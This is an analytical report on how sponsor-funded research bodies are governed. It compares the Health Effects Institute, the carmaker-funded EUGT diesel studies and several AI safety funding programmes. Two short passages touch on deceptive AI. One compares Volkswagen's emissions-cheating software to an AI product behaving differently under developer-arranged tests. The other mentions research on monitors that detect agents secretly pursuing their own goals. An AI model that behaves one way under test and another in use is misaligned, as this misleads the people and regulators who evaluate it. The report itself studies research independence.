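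The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) sets out the terms, which gave each side most of what it needed. An outside team would get complete access to the data so that it could answer the critics' questions. To keep the participants' records private, the team would work on a dedicated, secure computer system and return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original researchers would explain their data and methods but take no part in the new analysis, and they could print their comments at the back of the report. HEI could also offer a precedent, a similar reanalysis it had already run of studies of daily deaths.

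The choice of people probably mattered as much as the terms. HEI's board appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the work and excluded anyone who had worked on either study. It considered what candidates had said publicly about the new limits, and how they had said it, but did not automatically exclude those who had taken a position. Two members of the panel, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about this kind of research. Moolgavkar, among others, had suggested that the studies might not have allowed properly for smoking and other habits. A manufacturer would have found it difficult to dismiss the panel as friends of the Harvard team.

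Thirteen groups applied to do the reanalysis. The panel first judged their competence, then screened the best for three kinds of conflict: research meant to advance a position on the particle limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's own scientific review. The panel chose a mainly Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A separate advisory board, with members from industry, government, universities and other nonprofits, let interested parties comment on the plan and on early progress but gave them no vote.

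The team first audited a sample of the original records and found a few errors, such as participants whom the original researchers had wrongly coded or left out. Correcting these errors made no material difference. The team then repeated the calculations. For the Six Cities Study, it found a relative risk of 1.28, meaning the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, compared with 1.26 originally. For the ACS study, it found 1.18, compared with 1.17 originally.

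The second stage tested whether the results depended on choices the original researchers had made. The team added information that they had collected but not used, including exercise, lung function and marital status. For the ACS cities it also added local features such as income, temperature and the number of hospital beds. Most of these changes hardly moved the results. A few did:

- When the team allowed for the general fall in particle levels during the Six Cities Study, the link with deaths became much weaker, though it remained statistically significant.
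- Deaths in the ACS cities also rose with sulphur dioxide, another product of burning fuel. Including it in the calculation weakened the link with fine particles.
- Cities near each other tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so 154 cities supply less independent evidence than the number suggests. Methods that accounted for this also shrank the link.
- The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school.

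The Review Committee's panel then warned against overinterpreting the third result, because the method might have removed some of the real effect of pollutants that spread over whole regions. It also wrote that no single study of this type can establish that pollution causes deaths.

Both sponsors had a stake in the outcome. The manufacturers would have gained if the studies had been discredited, and the EPA had already based a rule on them. HEI's public report supported the EPA on the main finding but also included several complications that critics could use. The project could not fix weaknesses in the original data, such as the small number of cities in the Harvard study. But after July 2000, it was much harder to claim that the researchers had miscalculated or hidden something in their files.

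### Weak points in HEI's design

The reanalysis took three years and three months from Harvard's letter to publication. That was fast enough for the EPA, which was due to review the particle limits by 2002. An AI company may replace a model several times in that period, so a review that followed HEI's procedure would often be published after people had stopped using the model.

Sponsors also help shape the five-year plan. The Research Committee can ignore them, but it hears from them before it decides what to study, and bias in the choice of subjects would not show up in any single report. Some of HEI's findings are clearly unwelcome to car makers. In 2010 it reported strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, and a 2025 study found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns. These findings are good evidence that sponsors don't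 censor results, but weaker evidence that they don't bias the agenda, partly because HEI picked the findings for its own annual report.

A more specific objection concerns HEI Energy, the newer programme on oil and gas, which has two committees modelled on HEI's own. The 2025 annual report lists a scientist from ExxonMobil and another from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, as outside reviewers for the programme. Both organisations also fund HEI. Most of the other 19 people listed are from universities and government agencies, and outside reviewers do not make the committees' decisions. Still, HEI promises that sponsors take no part in evaluating its research, and that promise would be easier to believe if the list included no donors' employees.

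The Health Effects Institute (HEI) receives much less outside scrutiny than it gives others. In 1986 Congress asked its investigative office, the GAO, to examine HEI's structure, credibility, cost and success in reducing disputes, and the GAO reported its findings in *Air Quality Standards* (1986). A periodic bias review by people whom neither the EPA nor the manufacturers chose would test HEI's agenda better than a list of its successes.

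### EUGT and its research advisory board

EUGT began in 2007, when European cities were starting to restrict diesel cars and Volkswagen was preparing to sell them in the United States. The car-parts maker Bosch also funded it, according to The Car Guide's *BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen on the Hot Seat for Diesel Emissions Testing*. EUGT commissioned outside scientists rather than doing research itself, and The New York Times' *10 Monkeys and a Beetle* (2018) describes its aim as finding studies that might defend diesel.

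EUGT's executive director, Michael Spallek, had been chief medical officer of Volkswagen's commercial vehicles division, and employees of the car makers sat on its board. The independent part of EUGT was a research advisory board led by Helmut Greim, a toxicologist at the Technical University of Munich. After the scandal, Daimler said that scientists from well-known universities and institutes had followed and reviewed all of EUGT's research.

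Greim described how this worked in a Politico interview, reprinted in GMWatch's *German toxicologist embroiled in row over "rigged" diesel toxicity tests on monkeys*. The advisory board met three or four times a year, and representatives of BMW, Volkswagen and Daimler always attended. Greim was arguing that the companies' bosses could not claim ignorance, but their representatives' attendance also means that the scientists reviewed EUGT's work with its sponsors present. At HEI, sponsors take no part in the Review Committee's evaluations, and the committee can count on HEI to publish its criticisms.

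Greim also gave evidence to a German parliamentary inquiry into diesel emissions. *Fragen zum Beweisbeschluss SV-2* (Greim, 2016), his written answers dated August 2016, addressed the toxicology of nitrogen oxides, the gases at the centre of the scandal. According to The New York Times, he told the inquiry that nobody could establish a direct link between nitrogen dioxide pollution and lung disease. Greim has said that the facts often agree with industry's position and that this is not his fault. He may sincerely believe this, which would also be consistent with industrial selection, where a sponsor chooses a chairman who is already sympathetic rather than trying to change anyone's mind.

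EUGT's research on low-emission zones, which bar the most polluting vehicles from parts of a city, shows how useful such work could be. In *Effectiveness of Low Emission Zones*, Morfeld, Groneberg and Spallek (2014) compared readings inside and outside the zones in 17 German cities, before and after each zone began. They estimated that the zones had cut nitrogen dioxide by at most 4%. Spallek was EUGT's director, and the paper discloses his affiliation.

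The paper used a large set of official measurements and may well be right about the zones it covered. But those zones kept out only the oldest vehicles, mainly diesels that met no European emission standard later than the first, Euro 1, so the small effect it found is weak evidence against stricter zones. Germany's Federal Environment Agency went further and called the methods of EUGT's two low-emission-zone studies dubious. By then the OECD and a British health advisory body had cited the research. An Austrian court had also relied on it in 2014, when it ruled against residents of Graz who wanted limits on diesel traffic, and its decision did not mention who had paid for the research.

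### The test on ten monkeys

In 2012 the World Health Organization classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. EUGT wanted to show that modern diesels were much cleaner than older ones, so it hired the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque, New Mexico, a respected laboratory that had also worked for the EPA.

In 2014, ten macaques in airtight chambers breathed diluted exhaust from a new Volkswagen Beetle for four hours at a time, while cartoons played to keep them calm. A few weeks later they breathed exhaust from a late-1990s Ford pickup truck, according to Hall and Bale (2018) in National Geographic. If all ten animals had the Beetle first, both the order of the tests and the difference in exhaust could have affected the results.

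Volkswagen supplied the car, a Beetle, and its engineers supervised the installation of the rollers it ran on. The car contained the software Volkswagen was then using to cheat on official emissions tests. When the software detected a laboratory test, it turned up the controls on nitrogen oxides, so the monkeys breathed a small fraction of the nitrogen dioxide the car gave off in normal driving. On the road, the car's emissions were up to 40 times the legal limit, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2018) by Margo Oge. The software did not affect the soot filter, which was a real improvement on older diesels.

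Jake McDonald, the scientist in charge, testified that he had not known about the software, and Daimler and BMW said the same. "I feel like a chump," McDonald said. To catch the fraud, somebody would have had to measure the exhaust on the open road. An advisory board could hardly have caught it by reading a research plan, and buying a car from a dealer would not have helped, since Volkswagen had put such software in about 11 million vehicles. Safety researchers who test an AI model under conditions arranged by its developer have a similar problem, because a sound experiment can still give a false picture of the product customers use.

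The test did not give Volkswagen the result it wanted, although accounts differ on how far short it fell. DW's *Exhaust monkey test backfires on German carmakers* (2018) relayed a story in the newspaper Bild, which had seen a 58-page laboratory report. According to Bild, monkeys that breathed the Beetle's exhaust had more inflamed airways than those that breathed the old Ford's, even with the cheating software running. An unnamed person involved in rewriting the report told Bild they had tried and failed to soften the results. The New York Times, working from court documents, reported only that the study had no clear finding.

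### Why the monkey study stayed unpublished

EUGT's critics say the companies suppressed the study. Oge wrote that they decided not to release the results. Bild reported that EUGT received a rewritten report in June 2017 and then withheld the last instalment of about $72,000, having already paid $649,000.

Under the contract, the laboratory would be paid in full only if it produced a publishable paper, which gave it a reason to publish. In August 2016 Spallek emailed the laboratory that it was time to finalise the report and present the study's problems in a scientific way. He listed many flaws in the method but did not mention the cheating software, which Volkswagen had admitted to almost a year earlier. In court, Volkswagen's lawyer implied that McDonald had kept pushing for publication to collect the final payment. McDonald replied that the client had chosen to continue. The laboratory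 later told DW that the study did not meet its standards for a peer-reviewed paper.

Both explanations may be partly true. The study seems to have been poor, and its sponsors had no reason to regret that it went unpublished. But EUGT had no rule requiring it to publish studies regardless of their quality or results. HEI would have published the laboratory's report with a commentary listing its defects, and readers could have decided how much the inflamed airways meant. EUGT dissolved in June 2017, the month of the rewritten report, and left nobody with a duty to publish it. The public learned of the test in January 2018, only because American owners of Volkswagen diesels had sued the company.

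The reaction in Germany was mostly about the animals. DW's *German automakers condemn diesel tests on monkeys* (2018) reported that Volkswagen apologised for the test and called its methods wrong. Volkswagen suspended its chief lobbyist, Daimler suspended its representative on EUGT's board, and the companies ruled out further studies on living beings. None of these steps would stop a sponsor from having its own former medical officer run a research group, or from leaving an awkward result unpublished.

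### The Aachen nitrogen dioxide study

EUGT's other notorious study was more respectable. Uniklinik RWTH Aachen, a university hospital, had 25 healthy volunteers breathe nitrogen dioxide at different concentrations for three hours, once a week for four weeks. According to the hospital's *FAQs on the NO2 Study*, a February 2018 statement, the experiment took place in early 2014 and EUGT paid 220,000 euros. The researchers looked for early signs of an immune response in blood, sputum and breath. They expected effects at least at the highest concentration but found none that were statistically significant. They published the results in 2016.

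The volunteers breathed a single gas, at levels the hospital considered safe for short exposures, though some press reports called the study a test of diesel fumes on humans. Its main purpose was to help set limits on the gas in workplaces such as welding shops. A scientist in Munich had devised the study in 2010 or 2011, before Aachen became involved.

The hospital's institute accepts industry money on four conditions: no influence on the study's design, no influence on how it is carried out, freedom to publish, and openness about the funding. It said that EUGT had met all four, and that the only contact with EUGT's staff during the work was an occasional phone call to ask when it would be finished. DW's *German clinic defends auto firms' NO2 test ethics* (2018) reports that Thomas Kraus, who led the study, also said EUGT had not interfered. Nothing in the public record contradicts these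 statements. The paper was published, and the researchers had written the proposal themselves, which both count in their favour.

The hospital also argued that a conflict of interest would matter only if the client had influenced the study or blocked publication of results it disliked. That leaves out the decision about which proposal to fund. A regulator can learn something about a welder's shift from exposing healthy non-smokers for three hours, but very little about a child with asthma who lives beside a busy road for ten years. Both are reasonable subjects, but a car maker would much rather pay for research on the first. The hospital acknowledged that even a reversible early reaction might lead to harm under long or repeated exposure, and noted in its introduction that scientists cannot control how others interpret their results.

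An ethics committee had assessed the Aachen proposal, and Greim said that an ethics committee had also approved the monkey test. The Aachen committee had eight voting members, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a patients' representative, and a bioethicist at the University of Bonn told DW that it was independent of the funders. Its job was to protect the volunteers, so it could turn down a dangerous study but had no reason to ask whether EUGT also funded research that might embarrass a car maker.

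DieselNet's *Volkswagen animal tests* (2018) defended both projects as legitimate research by reputable institutions and reported no sign of bias from the industry's money. That is a fair judgment of the Aachen study itself, but not of the Albuquerque one, because the sponsor had rigged the car.

### The two designs side by side

| | Health Effects Institute | EUGT |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | The EPA and vehicle and engine makers, historically about half each | Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW, with Bosch |
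| Who chose studies | A committee of outside scientists, by open competition, with final approval by a board acceptable to both sides | EUGT, with a former Volkswagen doctor as director and car company employees on its board |
| Who reviewed them | A separate committee that had no part in choosing them | A research advisory board of outside scientists, with company representatives at its meetings |
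| Duty to publish | Every result, with the reviewers' commentary | No general duty known; the Aachen researchers had free publication rights |
| Outcome | The reanalysis upheld findings that supported stricter limits; HEI still operates | The Aachen study appeared in 2016 and the monkey study never did; EUGT dissolved in 2017 |

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The duty to publish has the clearest link to an outcome, since it would have required EUGT to publish the monkey study whatever its quality. The effect of the funding source is harder to assess, because it depends less on any single decision than on what a director expects to happen afterwards.

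### Joint government and industry funding as a safeguard

When a regulator and the companies it regulates each pay half of a research body's budget, the body risks losing one funder if it favours the other. The manufacturers could have stopped paying if HEI had dismissed the critics of the Six Cities Study, and the EPA could have done the same if HEI had looked for excuses to reject the study. HEI's board therefore had equally good reasons to put Moolgavkar on the panel and to protect Harvard's data.

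Joint funding still leaves some subjects exposed, because it protects research best on questions where the funders disagree. For example, a study of whether the EPA's own laboratory tests were missing most of the pollution from diesel cars might have embarrassed both the EPA and the car makers, so neither would have had much reason to press for it.

It also depends on both the EPA and industry continuing to pay, and HEI's latest accounts show the EPA's share falling. The EPA granted HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or roughly $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HEI reports that the EPA gave its main air pollution programme $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 and $2.2 million in the year to June 2025. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, so the EPA's grant to the main programme fell from 82% of the industry total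 to 42%.

The EPA's contracts for energy research more than doubled over the same period, from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so its total payments to HEI rose. That helps HEI pay its staff, but money for oil and gas research does not balance the car makers' contributions to research on exhaust. Grant income can also vary from year to year for accounting reasons, so one low figure does not prove that the EPA is withdrawing.

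HEI is less able to absorb a withdrawal of funding than it used to be. It ran deficits of $2.2 million in the year to June 2024 and $2.5 million in the year to June 2025, which reduced its net assets from $10.6 million to $5.9 million. At the latest rate, they would run out before the end of 2027. HEI still began 2026 with a new five-year plan and calls for new studies.

The political outlook for the government's share is poor. *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental agencies and strongly opposes the current administration's policy, records a proposal to cut the EPA's fiscal 2026 budget by 54.4%. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported that the agency also confirmed in 2025 that it would break up its research office, which had described the partnership with HEI in the 2019 fact sheet. A cut to the whole agency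 might not affect HEI, but a grant to an outside research body is easier to end than most of what the EPA does.

A change in what the EPA wants could damage HEI as much as a funding cut. EDGI also reports that the agency's leadership has pledged to free industries from environmental rules and lower their costs. If the regulator and the manufacturers both come to prefer weaker limits, HEI's two kinds of sponsor will no longer check each other. HEI would then rely mostly on its committees and its publication rule to keep its research honest. Similarly, if a government and AI developers paid for safety research together, the government's share would be a safeguard only while the government wanted to hear about faults in AI systems.

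## Who chooses the projects: university consortia and pooled AI safety funds

At the Health Effects Institute, outside scientists recommend which studies to fund after hearing the sponsors' views on priorities. University partnerships with companies have often given sponsors much more power. In a 2010 report, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, examined ten energy research agreements, worth $883 million in total, between companies and US universities and federal laboratories. Eight let sponsors fully control how professors' proposals were evaluated and selected, and none required independent peer review before an award, according to Inside Higher Ed.

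Several universities replied that their contracts were a poor guide to their actual practice. Stanford said it did conduct rigorous peer review. The University of California, Berkeley, said its ordinary rules applied to a partnership whether or not the contract repeated them. These replies have some merit, but a practice that no contract requires can lapse when the staff change or a sponsor becomes less patient. AI safety research now has its own consortia and pooled funds, some of which give sponsors as much control as the energy agreements did.

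### The Center on Responsible AI and Governance

The Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG) is a partnership between Ohio State, Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers universities. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for its administration under an award made in 2025, and member companies pay for research. CRAIG lists 11 members, among them Meta, Cisco, Ford, Honda, Merck and the insurer Nationwide. Its Industry Advisory Board chooses which projects to fund. Large companies pay dues of $50,000 for two votes on the board, and smaller ones pay $25,000 for one.

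The members influence the choice of projects before that vote. CRAIG's *Request for Proposals* describes an annual cycle in which academics and members first meet to identify gaps in knowledge. The centre turns these gaps into themes and invites professors at the four universities to propose projects. In 2026, professors could submit short proposals from 1 to 27 April. CRAIG's leaders and the members were then to pick eight to ten finalists, give them feedback and hear a 20-minute pitch from each in early June. The members were to make the final choice on 15 June. One of the six scoring criteria was "Responsiveness to Industry Needs", and the application form asked how members could use the results. Each winning project also gets an industry adviser, whose duties include keeping the project in line with members' priorities.

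A professor therefore learns what the members want before writing a proposal. The call accepts ideas outside its themes but describes projects within them as "most likely to match industry member interests". Most awards are $50,000 to $75,000 for one year, and few people will spend a month on a proposal for that sum if they expect the sponsors to dislike it.

The themes are broad and include who should be liable when AI causes injuries, what gaps existing regulation leaves, and how AI affects the mental health of workers and students. But judging by their titles, none of the four projects that CRAIG funded for 2026–27 seems to address those questions. Three are computer science projects on auditing, attacking or controlling AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The fourth is about how companies can use "lean" management tools to scale up responsible AI. Four grants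 in one year are weak evidence of bias. The members may have rejected proposals on liability, or nobody may have submitted one, and an outsider can't tell which without the list of rejected applications.

Pooling limits any one company's influence. As a full member, Meta would hold between 9% and 17% of the votes, depending on how many of the other ten pay the higher rate. Most of the others mainly buy AI systems rather than develop them, so they have good reason to learn where a developer's products fail. These opposing interests are weaker than those that protect the Health Effects Institute, because companies that use AI can also be sued over it, and they share Meta's interest in light regulation and limited liability. Public agencies can join as members, but NSF's own contribution goes to overheads, not to the projects members vote on.

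CRAIG openly states that paying members receive a royalty-free licence to all the intellectual property its research generates, and it lists a better reputation among the benefits. Baylor University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance* also lists access to results and tools before their wider release. Meta is therefore a linked company by the centre's own description. None of this is improper in a programme whose purpose is research that industry can use, but a member would be misleading people if it cited the centre's work as independent evidence that its products were safe.

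CRAIG's public description of membership sets no limit on how long a member can delay a paper. Agreements at other centres in the NSF programme have commonly let a company ask for a delay, sometimes of up to a year, to protect patents or trade secrets.

The programme has also long used outside evaluators, though CRAIG's public description does not mention one. An evaluator typically attends the industry board's meetings, surveys members and faculty every year about how the centre is working, and reports the results. The surveys mostly measure whether participants are satisfied with the partnership. Members would probably be very satisfied with a centre that funded only projects convenient to them, so high satisfaction does not show that project selection is unbiased.

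### Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project

ExxonMobil, General Electric, Toyota and the oil services company Schlumberger sponsored Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project. Each sponsor had one vote on the project's management committee and nobody else could vote, so the sponsors had the final say, as at CRAIG.

The companies seem to have been less involved in the earlier stages. Sally Benson, the project's director, told Inside Higher Ed that her staff picked the projects and recommended them to the companies. The staff included postdoctoral researchers, permanent employees and team leaders from Stanford and the California Institute of Technology. The companies had approved every recommendation in 12 rounds. Benson thought it was reasonable that they could refuse, since the money was entirely theirs, but she also thought it was important that they had chosen to respect the staff's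 technical advice.

Twelve rounds without a rejection are fairly good evidence that the companies and the staff seldom disagreed. If the companies had been inclined to reject something in one round out of five, they would have had only about a 7% chance of approving everything 12 times in a row. The record is much weaker evidence of why they agreed. The companies may have deferred to the scientists, so that their votes hardly mattered, or the scientists may have learned what the companies would accept and recommended only that. In the second case, the companies' votes affected every round even without a rejection.

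### The slate vote at the Energy Biosciences Institute

BP was the sole sponsor of the Energy Biosciences Institute, a partnership with Berkeley, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. Its governing board had four members from BP and four from the academic partners. A measure needed a majority, so either side could block it by voting together.

The board voted on a slate, a complete list of the projects proposed for funding, which it had to accept or reject as a whole. Berkeley's spokesman, Dan Mogulof, said BP therefore could not "cherry-pick individual projects". The board had approved every slate unanimously.

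Mogulof was right about the vote itself, but how much a slate protects an unwelcome project depends on what happens after a rejection. In an invented example, a slate has ten projects. The sponsor values nine of them at 1 point each and dislikes the tenth by 3 points, so the whole slate is worth 6 points to it. If rejection means no research that year, the sponsor will accept the slate. But if it can send the slate back and later receive only the nine projects it likes, worth 9 points, it will reject the slate whenever it would lose less than 3 points by waiting. A slate vote therefore protects the tenth project only when the delay would hurt the sponsor more than the project does, or when the people who wrote the slate would refuse to change it.

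Suppose the people choosing the projects think there is a 10% chance that one particular project out of ten will make the sponsor vote no. If the board votes on each project separately, only that project is at risk, and the expected number blocked or delayed is 0.1. If the board votes on all ten as a slate, the expected number is 1, because a no vote would also stop or delay nine projects by colleagues who had nothing to do with the controversial one. A slate makes it harder for the sponsor to pick favourites, but a cautious director would leave off some projects that the same director would have risked in separate votes.

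Applicants can also anticipate rejection, so a professor who hears that a topic never reaches the board will propose something else. The Center for American Progress raised a related concern that the academics, who held half the board's seats, might hesitate to use their veto for fear of alienating the institute's only funder. The universities would have lost salaries and students' places in a deadlock, while BP would have lost some research.

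Nothing in the public record shows that Berkeley's scientists censored themselves, and the Center for American Progress did not claim that BP had silenced anyone. Unanimous approval cannot settle the question, because one would expect it whether the sponsor deferred to the scientists or they deferred to the sponsor. The proposals that staff rejected before the vote would be better evidence, as would an approved slate that included a study likely to embarrass BP. The vote would also be safer if the sponsor had to approve the year's total budget before seeing any projects, because the scientists would then have much less reason to guess its preferences, at least until the next year's budget.

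### The AI Safety Fund under the Meridian Institute

In October 2023, four AI companies tried using an outside organisation to separate their funding from the choice of projects. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduced a fund of more than $10 million for research by academics, nonprofits and startups. The forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The announcement did not state how much each donor gave.

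Besides the research, the companies stood to gain a way to show they were keeping a promise. Earlier that year they had pledged at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the forum called the fund an important part of meeting that pledge.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that had worked mainly on subjects such as climate, food and public health, administered the fund. It was supported by an advisory committee of independent experts, people with grant-making experience and experts from AI companies, so the fund was never completely separate from the companies. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) described the work as a partnership with the forum that would draw on the technical expertise of its member companies. That expertise is hard to find elsewhere, but the committee's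 company members would have been advising on tests of their employers' or competitors' products.

For the first round, Meridian invited researchers to apply instead of holding an open competition. The fund paid $4 million to 12 recipients, mostly for ways of testing whether models have dangerous abilities. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed. This rule made the projects practical, since outsiders can use a deployed model without special access. It also excluded tests of unreleased models, the research most likely to cost a company money because it can find a reason not to release a model.

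The second round was more open. Late in 2024 the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content such as faked images. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered between $350,000 and $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It described the fund as independent of its funders and promised that criticizing them would not disqualify an applicant. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy. None of the eight review criteria, which included feasibility, ethics and plans for outside feedback, concerned the work's usefulness to the sponsors. Researchers had to make their results openly available unless they could show that this would be dangerous.

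On paper, this process was much better protected than CRAIG's. An applicant who wanted to show that a sponsor's model was unsafe could point to a written assurance and did not have to pitch the idea to the sponsor.

### The forum's takeover of the fund

Biosecurity applications were due on 20 January 2025. On 12 May, Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. It blamed its already weak finances, a shrinking pipeline of work and a hostile funding climate for US nonprofits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish closing by the end of September. The Frontier Model Forum, which dates the announcement to June, then took over managing the fund.

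When Meridian failed, the fund had no second independent administrator ready, and its management passed to the sponsors' own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Nothing suggests that the AI companies wanted Meridian to fail. An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's transition notice presents the change as an improvement because of the forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". All six directors named in the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work for member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), most of them in policy or public affairs. The forum's own staff may well judge proposals fairly, but their employer answers to the companies whose models the grantees test.

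The forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in the second round of grants in November 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a rigorous review of over 100 proposals. It does not state whether Meridian's reviewers had chosen the recipients before the forum took charge, which matters a good deal for judging how independent the round was.

The projects look serious. Apollo Research, which was a nonprofit when it became known for testing whether AI systems deceive people, received money to build monitors that detect agents secretly pursuing their own goals. The University of Illinois is measuring the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, is testing whether agents can carry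 out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. It had already used the fund's money to develop 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research.

At least six of the 11 projects concern biological threats or cybersecurity. The forum says it mainly works in these fields, and developers in them can often respond to an unfavorable finding by adding a filter. None of the titles mentions harm to ordinary customers from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The four subjects in the calls for proposals had already excluded such harm, so even impartial reviewers could not have changed this. The people who write the calls therefore influence what the funded research discovers at least as much as the people who rank the applications.

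SecureBio and another second-round winner, Nemesys Insights, had both received money from the fund before. They may have won again because their work was good, but Holman and Bruner's simulation gives some reason for caution about rewarding groups for output that the same sponsors helped them produce. A bias review could check whether new applicants with different methods had a fair chance.

The forum also makes grants outside the fund's open calls. With Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, it paid for a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners do work relevant to making viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of tasks. Half could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and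 the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A combined estimate put the AI group's chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the internet group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

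In June 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* said that an "independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts" would review the trial's findings and decide whether and when to release them. Hong and colleagues disclose that each funder had a representative on the board that authorised publication, although the funders had no authority over the trial's design. There is a good reason to review such a study before release, since it could help someone make a weapon. But the AI companies' association had a seat on a board that could block a study of those companies' products.

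The board allowed the study to be published in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. The paper includes the results that were less comfortable for the companies, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not easily have changed the main question to suit anyone. However, the main result was reassuring, so the arrangement has not faced its hardest test. If AI had made beginners five times as likely to succeed, keeping the study private could have been justified on security grounds and would also have served the companies' commercial interests, and an outsider could not have told which reason had prevailed.

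By 2026 the fund had at most $2.8 million left to distribute, before administrative costs. The annual report gives its size as $12 million, and the two rounds used about $9.2 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reserves the rest for narrowly defined projects on "urgent bottlenecks" in safety research. That could be an efficient use of a small sum, but it gives the manager more discretion than a broad open call would, because someone has to decide what counts as a bottleneck.

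### The Alignment Project

The corporate donors to The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund, have the smallest formal role of any sponsors described here. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant made up roughly a fifth of the fund. If OpenAI had withdrawn, the fund would have shrunk but survived, whereas the Energy Biosciences Institute had only one sponsor.

OpenAI says its money paid for more projects from a pool that experts had already reviewed. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page credits an expert advisory board but does not specify whether the board, the institute's staff or a government official makes the final decision on each grant. Since the institute runs the process, it presumably makes the final decision, but a public fund that takes company money should state this explicitly.

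Applicants had written their proposals before OpenAI announced its gift, so they had less reason to tailor them to the company. The timing also meant that OpenAI could learn what kind of research it would be paying for before it committed the money, as in a slate vote. Unlike a vote against a slate, however, a refusal by OpenAI would have reduced the number of grants without stopping the rest, so the institute had less to fear from including a project that OpenAI might dislike. In any later round, applicants will know that OpenAI is a donor, and the institute will have a reason to want it to give again. The institute has said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

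OpenAI gets public credit for its funding and may be able to use the research. Some other backers could get more, because the project offers its grantees investment from private funders who want to turn alignment research into commercial products. A donor that also invests gets an early look at promising teams, and a researcher who hopes to found a company has a reason to keep potential investors happy. The institute could reduce this problem by delaying any talk of investment until the research is public.

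The institute also has some ties to the companies. It advertises to recruits that its senior staff include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, and that it has "priority access to top models". Former employees know things about AI development that few other civil servants do, and the institute could not test unreleased models without the developers' cooperation. A bias review should still record both ties, because a company that has no control over a regulator's budget may still control its access to models.

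The choice of subject also makes the arrangement easier to sustain. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover abstract fields such as computational complexity, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI says it wants outsiders to explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans, including some that would matter if today's methods fail. This is a sensible use of independent researchers, and the results are unlikely to reflect badly on a particular product. The project's safeguards would face more pressure if it funded, for instance, a comparison of how often each donor's released models deceive their users.

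### The arrangements against the professors' principles

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which represents US academics, has published the most detailed standard for such partnerships. Its *Recommended Principles & Practices to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* (2012), a version issued for public comment, contains 56 principles. The AAUP recommends that academics hold a majority of the votes on any committee that selects proposals or makes awards. It also recommends that independent experts with no financial interest in the field review the applications, and that nobody be able to award money to their own laboratory or department.

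Under its publication rule, a sponsor may delay a paper by at most 30 to 60 days to remove confidential business information or file for a patent. The sponsor may suggest changes, but the researcher must be free to refuse them.

Jennifer Washburn, the journalist who wrote the Center for American Progress report criticizing the energy partnerships, also helped to prepare the AAUP's report. Stanford's and Berkeley's failure to meet the AAUP's principles therefore doesn't independently confirm her criticism. However, the AAUP based 35 of its 56 principles closely on earlier statements by academic bodies, and a Cornell faculty committee had already concluded in 2004 that a sponsor should have a voice in managing an alliance but not equal representation.

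The principles were written for universities, so applying them to the two AI funds means replacing "academics" with "people independent of the sponsors".

| Arrangement | Who makes the final choice | Independent majority? | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAIG | Member companies | No | Members get early access; public terms set no limit on delay |
| Stanford energy project | Four sponsors | No | Critics of the contracts did not allege censorship |
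| Energy Biosciences Institute | Four BP and four academic board members | No, an even split | Critics of the contracts did not allege censorship |
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian at first; the forum has managed it since 2025 | Unclear under Meridian; no public guarantee since | The 2024 biosecurity call asked for open results, with exceptions for dangerous ones |
| The Alignment Project | A process run by the UK AI Security Institute | Apparently yes | OpenAI's announcement claims no right to review or delay papers |

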